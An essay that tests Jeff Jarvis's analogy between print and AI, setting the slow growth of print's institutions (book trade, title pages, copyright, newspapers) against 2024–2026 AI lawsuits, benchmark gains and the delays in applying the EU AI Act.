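Jarvis also told the senators that the first American copyright act, in 1790, covered only charts, maps and books, and that the law did not cover newspapers until 1909. He was answering the *New York Times*'s claim, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, that strong copyright had protected newsgatherers since the nation's founding. Alex Wright likewise writes in *What 19th-Century Media Can Teach Us About the Future* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) that news was largely outside copyright before 1909 and that editors copied freely from one another. Jarvis points out that Congress helped them from 1792 by letting newspapers mail copies to each other for free.

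Under these rules the number of American newspapers grew from 37 at the end of the Revolutionary War to more than 20,000 in 1900. This is good evidence against the *Times*, but it also counts against Jarvis's timeline, in which copyright is the first business model for print, because American newspapers had their greatest period of growth without copyright.

### When did printing begin to pay?

If printers had no business model before copyright, they went without one for 256 years. Ada Palmer describes a much shorter delay in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*. Printers had to pay for a whole edition before selling any copies, and fifteenth-century Europe had almost no experience distributing mass-produced goods. She says Gutenberg printed 300 Bibles, sold seven in his small landlocked town and went bankrupt. The lender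 who seized his press failed too, and so did his apprentices, some of whom fled to Venice.

A printer in Venice could give ten Bibles to each of thirty ship captains, each bound for a different city. Book fairs came later, and a printer might arrive at one with a thousand copies of a single book and go home with five copies each of two hundred different books. Palmer thinks printers only started making money in the 1490s, about forty years after the invention of the press.

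The explanation is persuasive, but the part about Gutenberg is doubtful. In March 1455 Enea Silvio Piccolomini, the future Pius II, wrote that he had seen sheets of the Bible at Frankfurt and had heard that every copy had a buyer before the printing was finished. The edition he described was also smaller, at 158 or 180 copies. Johann Fust, the lender who took Gutenberg to court that year, then ran a successful press with Gutenberg's former assistant Peter Schöffer, whose shop was still correcting proofs in 1475. Gutenberg's debts may have ruined him even though people wanted the book.

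Sweynheym and Pannartz fit Palmer's account better. They had spent heavily on materials, and by March 1472 they were bankrupt. According to Torch, Bussi used the preface to their latest book to list what they had printed and ask Pope Sixtus IV for a bailout. The trade flourished in Venice. Böninger (2020), in *Da Vespasiano da Bisticci a Franz Renner e Bartolomeo Lupoto*, discusses archival documents on the book trade between Venice and Florence in 1477. By 1500, according to the New York Academy of Medicine's *The Culture of Venetian Print*, about 150 Venetian presses had produced more than 4,000 editions, over twice the output of Paris. The industry seems unlikely to have grown so large if nobody made money before the 1490s, so Palmer's date is probably a little late for Venice.

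Printers also moved beyond ancient authors well before Luther, sooner than Jarvis allows. By the count Monfasani cites, ancient texts made up only about 12 per cent of the books printed at Rome before 1501, and most of those appeared in the first few years of printing there.

By the 1530s, printers were working to the schedule of the book fairs. *The Culture of Correction in Renaissance Europe*, in the London Review of Books, recounts how the printer Balthasar Ruch attacked his partner Thomas Platter with a heavy piece of pine as the Frankfurt fair approached in 1536. The trade was stressful, and it depended on selling copies. Copyright later made it safer to invest in a new book by stopping rivals from printing it.

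### Title pages and page numbers

The most accurate of Jarvis's dates is about 1500, for the familiar form of the book. Historians usually trace the printed title page to a papal bull that Fust and Schöffer issued in 1463. Arnold ter Hoernen of Cologne printed a sermon in 1470 with both a title page and numbered leaves. So both features existed by 1480, when Jarvis sets his imaginary conference, though few delegates would have seen them.

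Title pages were usual by about 1500, but printers had not settled what belonged on them. *exe libris 5* (2012) describes a 1513 edition of Perotti's *Cornucopiae*, a vast commentary on Latin, from the press of Aldus Manutius. Its title page lists the full contents, perhaps partly as an advertisement, but the printers' names and the date appear only on the last page.

Page numbers spread more slowly. Most books printed before 1501 have none, and early printers who used numbers generally counted leaves, so two pages shared one number. Aldus numbered each page of an earlier *Cornucopiae* in 1499, but the practice became normal only in the later sixteenth century. Jarvis's date for page numbers is at least fifty years too early.

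### The dates under one rule

Jarvis dates the newspaper by its first example, when almost nobody in Europe could buy one. He dates copyright by the first general statute, in 1710, which leaves out more than two centuries of printing privileges before it. The table dates each institution both ways, with years after 1454 in brackets.

| Institution | First known instance | General adoption | Jarvis's date |
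|---|---|---|---|
| Editors of printed books | by 1468 (14) | about 1500 (46) | after 1470 |
| Working book trade | by 1477, Venice (23) | 1490s (about 40) | 1710, with copyright (256) |
| Title page | 1463 (9) | about 1500 (46) | about 1500 (46) |
| Page numbers | 1470, on leaves (16) | later 1500s (100 or more) | about 1500 (46) |
| Legal protection from copying | 1469 for a printer (15); by 1486 for a text (32) | 1710, in Britain (256) | 1710 (256) |
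| Newspaper | 1605 (151) | by about 1635, in Germany (181) | 1605 (151) |

If we count from first instances, everything except the newspaper appeared within 32 years, which one person could have lived to see. Legal protection then comes more than a century before the newspaper instead of a century after it. If we count from general adoption, copyright takes 256 years and the newspaper about 181, but editing and the book trade still take less than fifty. Jarvis's claim that print's institutions came generations later is therefore true of some of them, and 150 years is not typical by either count.

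## Does the delay in print predict the pace of adaptation to AI?

Jarvis admits that his case is weakest on speed. He tells critics who think change comes much faster now than it did in the age of print that it is happening slowly and has "just barely begun". In his essay on AI, which (Roughly) Daily reposted, he also writes that the change people think is moving fast "is likely only the beginning".

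This doesn't quite answer the objection, because a change can be both fast and only just beginning. Tom Wheeler, writing for Brookings, also thinks AI's secondary effects are only starting to appear, but he concludes that recent months have brought "the slowest pace of AI-driven change we will ever see". Jarvis has to assume that AI will follow print's timetable to get from "barely begun" to "slow".

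Jarvis's reply works better as a claim about what people do with the technology, since his critics are usually talking about the technology itself. AI could improve very quickly while courts, schools and publishers take decades to adjust. That leaves open how many decades they would need, and whether the history of print is a good guide to that number.

### Nine dates from one method

The simplest way to get a prediction from print is to add one of print's delays to a starting date for the new technology. The table does this for three starting dates and three delays, with each delay counted from the Gutenberg Bible.

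| Clock starts with | First printing privilege (15 years) | Newspaper (151 years) | Copyright by statute (256 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic computer, 1945 | 1960 | 2096 | 2201 |
| Web browser, 1994 | 2009 | 2145 | 2250 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2037 | 2173 | 2278 |

The nine predicted dates range from 1960 to 2278, and two have already passed. All three starting dates are defensible, and all three delays happened. Changing the starting date moves the prediction by up to 77 years, but changing the institution moves it by up to 241. Even if everybody agreed on when the digital revolution began, they would still have to choose which of print's institutions to use as the model, and the history of print gives no basis for that choice.

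The speed objection adds another unknown, which is how much faster society adapts now than it did to print. If it adapts twice as fast, the newspaper's 151 years become about 75, and the counterpart to the newspaper arrives in about 2070, counting from the browser. At five times the speed, it arrived in 2024, and at ten times, in 2009. Nobody knows the right number, and the only way to measure it would be to wait for the institution to appear.

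The 151-year delay also overstates how long adaptation took. Most of it was spent waiting for a regular postal service, and slow adaptation explains at most about 45 years. Adding 45 years to 1994 gives 2039, and adding them to 2022 gives 2067. These dates are more reasonable than 2145, but they still depend on one newspaper in one city.

Naughton (2018), in *The State of Informed Bewilderment*, calls it a stroke of luck that "we've conducted this experiment once before". Print shows what can happen, including a wait of generations for something that later seems obvious, but a single case can't show how much the result would vary from case to case. A forecaster would want several cases, and later media provide some. Jarvis's timeline continues with radio in the 1920s and television in the 1950s. The United States set up a federal commission to regulate radio in 1927, less than seven years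 after the first commercial station went on the air.

Radio, like the Linotype, arrived in a world that already had regulators, courts and newspapers, so it is probably a better guide to AI than Gutenberg's press.

### A machine that keeps changing

Jarvis says nobody improved the press itself until about 1800. A printer from 1480 could have found a print shop familiar three centuries later, so people built print's institutions around a machine that stayed the same.

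AI has not stayed the same for even a year. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. *ARC-AGI-3* reported that humans could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the result, which the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Even these lower scores are an enormous gain in eight months.

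It is at least as plausible that rapid changes in AI will slow the formation of institutions as that they will speed it up. Jarvis likes a remark by the writer Clay Shirky that a technology gets important when it gets boring. If that is right, people may not be able to build lasting institutions around AI until it settles down, and it shows no sign of doing so. A regulator who spends three years writing a rule for chatbots may finish it when most people are using something else. The fast pace of change that Jarvis's critics point to could therefore be the reason institutions adapt slowly, as he expects.

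The history of print also shows that how fast a society adapts doesn't depend only on the machine. In *We are an information revolution species*, Palmer (2023) describes Gutenberg's bulky Bibles, pocket-sized books about forty years later, and networks of news riders and pamphleteers twenty years after that. Printers used much the same press throughout, but they changed what they printed and how they got it to readers.

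### AI in court

Early printers had little legal help against pirates, but authors who object to AI companies can sue immediately under centuries-old laws.

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In the summer of 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. AP (2026) reported that a second judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them. According to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026), the two sides told the court in October that they expected the first payments to go out in the week of 23 November. The authors waited about two years for a settlement,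 which is fast compared with the pace of institutional change around 1500.

Another case went more slowly. In 2020 Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of points of law to train a search engine for lawyers. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), a story from Thomson Reuters's own news agency, describes the ruling as the first of its kind by an American appeals court. The judges, however, called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

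Copyright did not exist in 1480, so nobody then could have called a dispute over printing an ordinary copyright case. But even institutions that already exist can be too slow to be useful. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeals court ruled.

Neither case settled whether companies may train generative AI on copyrighted work. Anthropic's settlement was over pirated copies. In the Ross case, the judges explicitly said they were not ruling on generative AI, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect their reasoning to be tested almost immediately in other suits. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to a wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea.

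The lower courts have been just as cautious. In June 2025, the judges in Bartz's case and a similar case against Meta ruled only on the facts before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. Williams's (2026) *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* notes that the fair-use question was still open in early November 2026. Copyright owners filed another eight AI lawsuits that month, according to Harfield's (2026) *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

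Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, keeps a running list of news publishers that are suing AI companies and those that are making deals with them. In book publishing, *Publishers Weekly* counted at least 15 lawsuits by authors and roughly 10 by publishers, according to Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026), while some publishers were entering partnerships with AI companies. These private contracts let AI companies pay for content before the law is clear, much as printers relied on privileges before there was a general right.

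Jarvis now says that one institution is missing, a fair system to credit and support the sources AI draws on, but publishers have already proposed a candidate four years after ChatGPT. Entangled Text's *News publishers expand AI coalition as legal fights* (2026) reports that SPUR, a coalition of more than 80 publishers, has introduced a technical standard meant to track how AI agents use and cite their work and to report that use back to them. It is too early to say whether AI companies will adopt it.

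### A law without its inspectors

The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on AI, shows that a government can write rules quickly and still take years to make them work. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT's release. Its strictest duties are for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

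The EU postponed them a few days before that date. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Makers of products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices and machinery, have until 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers gave their reasons for the amendment in the opening recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking systems against the rules. The European Commission had listed much the same problems, along with a lack of guidance, when it proposed the amendment.

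EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name two kinds of authority, one to police the market and one to approve the bodies that inspect AI systems. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute found that by 17 June, more than ten months after the deadline, nine countries had named both authorities, twelve had made partial progress and six had named none.

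A rule becomes a working institution only when somebody enforces it and the people it binds know how to comply. By that test, the high-risk part of the AI Act is not yet a working institution. Other parts are further along. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the EU did not suspend the bans on certain practices or the duties on makers of general-purpose models, and that most of the transparency duties still applied from August 2026.

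Print had the same gap between rule and enforcement. Venice granted its first privilege in 1469, yet Aldus Manutius was still struggling to stop pirates more than thirty years later. If the EU keeps to its new dates, its rules for high-risk AI will apply between five and six years after ChatGPT's release, which is a shorter wait than print had for its first privilege. The EU could miss those dates too, but only a very long delay would bring the total to 151 years.

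Jarvis could fairly answer that he means new inventions like the newspaper, whereas lawsuits and product rules are old tools applied to a new problem, much as the printed books of 1480 imitated manuscripts. It may well be true that nobody has thought of the most important uses of AI yet. But this answer makes his claim very hard to test, because any institution that forms quickly can be dismissed as a leftover from the age of print.

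### One revolution, or six?

Ada Palmer's view that AI belongs to a single computer revolution is the best support for Jarvis's continuum. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), an interview with the novelist Ken Liu, she recalls people in Silicon Valley asking whether they are so special that they have had six Gutenberg revolutions, ten years apart. She tells them they are having only one, which keeps having new effects, as the press did through news networks, pamphlets and eventually the newspaper. She also thinks people pay too much attention to the past five years and too little to the past twenty.

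This favours Jarvis's long timescale over one that starts with ChatGPT. If Palmer is right, nobody should judge the digital revolution by the first four years of one of its products. But her timescale is longer than his. It starts in 1945, so 2026 corresponds to 1535 in Gutenberg years rather than 1486. By 1535 Europe had title pages, professional correctors, book fairs and a Reformation, so there was already plenty to discuss about the disruption print had caused.

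Liu traces AI job losses even further back, to a "gradual mechanization of humans" that began a century or more ago. Customer service was once skilled work, but companies reduced it to reading from scripts long before they had language models. In her 2023 essay, Palmer describes the whole period since Gutenberg as a single information revolution, twenty generations long. On that view, no new revolution began in 1945 or 1994, so there is no new starting date to count from.

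Palmer's account is persuasive as a description, but it doesn't include a timetable. She expects a series of effects, some soon and some late, with no single moment when the institutions are in place. In 2023 she also wrote that "this revolution will be faster" than Gutenberg's, so she accepts the continuum but doesn't expect change to take as long as it did with print.

Other historians distrust the comparison itself. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, Drimmer (2025) criticizes the slogan in her title and the "lazy, analogic use of history" by people who promote AI. She doesn't mention Jarvis, who uses the history much more carefully, but part of her argument applies to him. She writes that printed words do nothing sitting in a room by themselves. Printers needed things the press didn't supply: paper, roads and waterways to move their books, and people who could already read.

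If that is so, the 151-year delay depended on the conditions around the press, above all the post, and we can't assume that another technology will have the same delay. AI companies don't have to wait for roads or readers, since they can reach anybody with a phone on the day they release a product. AI may depend on something else that nobody has noticed, but we can't learn from the history of the Taxis riders what that is or how long it will take. Drimmer's objection is therefore stronger against the 151-year figure than against the general lesson that inventions need other things to become useful.

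### Is there time?

Even if Jarvis is right that there is time, people may not use it well. The Catholic Church had 63 years to adapt to print, but Jarvis told the World Economic Forum that it didn't realise what was going to happen until Luther came along, and that by the time it became terrified and tried to control print, it was too late.

The wars Jarvis mentions are a bigger problem. The German Peasants' War began in 1524, seventy years after the Gutenberg Bible, and the Thirty Years' War in 1618. Print was only one of many causes, and the second war owed much to disputes over dynasties and territory. But that war killed millions of people, and if it was part of the adjustment to print, as he suggests, then the long delay did not give Europeans time to make up their minds calmly.

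The danger did not end when institutions arrived. By 1618 Europe had editors, a profitable book trade, printing privileges and, for thirteen years, a newspaper. The Thirty Years' War still began that year and lasted until 1648, 62 years before the copyright statute of 1710. This history gives little support to the expectation that AI will become safe once its institutions have formed.

Jarvis also suspects that change may be happening faster than his comparison with print implies. In the same interview he said he had asked himself, "is our Martin Luther born yet?" He suggested that Black Lives Matter might be the start of a reformation, and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 the counter-reformation. He offered this tentatively and warned against drawing too many parallels. Black Lives Matter began in 2013, 19 years after the browser, while Luther's revolt began 63 years after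 Gutenberg's Bible. If the comparison holds, this reformation came more than three times as fast as the first, and Jarvis's estimate that the present corresponds to "about 1480" was too early.

Harm from AI has also arrived before the institutions to deal with it. When the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, it added a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the recitals, these systems were already in widespread use. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. This was quick for legislation, but too late to protect people who had already been depicted in such images.

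Experience with past changes is a better reason for Jarvis's confidence than the length of the delay after print. Palmer expects AI to threaten livelihoods, as print threatened those of scribes, but she points out that people now understand social safety nets, which Gutenberg's generations did not. People today also have centuries of examples of handling such changes well or badly. This knowledge would be an advantage even if the change took ten years instead of 150, provided that governments built the safety nets before people needed them.
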